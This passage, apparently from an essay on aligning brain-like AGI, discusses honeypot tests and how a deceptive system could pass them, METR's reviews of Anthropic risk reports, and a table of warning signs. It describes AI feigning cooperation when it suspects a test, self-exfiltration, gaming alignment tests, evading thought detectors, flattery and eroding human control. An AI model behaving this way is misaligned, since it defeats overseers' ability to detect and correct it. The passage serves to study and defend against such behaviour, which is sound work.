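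In all these audits, somebody chose the secret and trained it into a language model. A brain-like AGI's reward function might instead produce a desire that nobody would have thought to plant, and the AGI might have its own reasons to hide it. Auditors would therefore probably succeed less often with such a system than they did in these tests, although an auditor who could read a separate value function would have a tool that none of these investigators had.

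### When a failure can't be undone

With trial and error, a designer discovers a wrong motive only when the system acts on it. That is too late if the system acts by copying itself out of the lab, so the designer has to test it with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. But a system with a wrong motive can pass these tests by behaving well whenever an opportunity might be fake.

Good behaviour in such tests fits a system with good motives, and also one that has learned to feign cooperation, as behaviour-only rewards may teach it to do. Suppose the designer puts the chance of feigning at 20%. A sincere system passes every test. If a feigning system recognises every test, it passes them all too, so after 1,000 clean results the designer should still put the chance at 20%. If it fails to recognise one test in ten and misbehaves on it, then after 20 clean results the chance falls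 to

(0.2 × 0.9²⁰) / (0.2 × 0.9²⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.03

This assumes that the system is equally likely to fail to recognize each test. If all the tests share one giveaway, such as a bank account that never contains real money, a system that notices the giveaway will pass them all, and running more of them tells the designer nothing new. A designer learns more from a few very different tests than from many similar ones, and more still from tests in which the system doesn't know it is being observed.

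### METR's review of Anthropic

Companies already face this problem with language models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. One of its eight main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how these models were trained, and on an assessment of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

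Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that this risk was low. They wrote the review for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing.

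METR raised similar doubts in earlier reviews. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of its limited capabilities, but thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning without the tests making it obvious. In a review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

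The designer of a brain-like AGI could not count on the system being too weak to cause harm, because it would be built to be highly capable. The designer of the first such system would also have no earlier ones to learn from. That would leave only tests, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training simply taught the model to game them.

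### Warning signs

Each kind of reward tends to go wrong in its own way, so a designer can at least watch for the most likely failure. Each warning sign below could have an innocent explanation, and a system good at hiding its motives might show none of them.

| Reward or method | Warning sign | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| **Sympathy** | The system prefers ways of helping that avoid asking the person | It wants people to feel good, whatever they have chosen |
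| **Reward button** | It takes an interest in who guards the button and how | It is looking for an easier way to get a press |
| **Visible behaviour** | Its work is worse where inspectors seldom look | It values seeming finished over being finished |
| **Its own thoughts** | The trained detector goes quiet while a detector held back from training still fires | It has found thoughts that the first detector can't read |
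| **Value placed on a concept** | It prefers films of happy people to helping anyone | The engineers picked the wrong concept |
| **Approval** | Its answer to the same question changes with the listener's opinion | It is flattering people |
| **Human control** | People accept more of its proposals and understand fewer of them | It is slowly talking them out of control |
| **Curiosity** | It keeps asking for equipment that its task doesn't need | Its curiosity outweighs the task |
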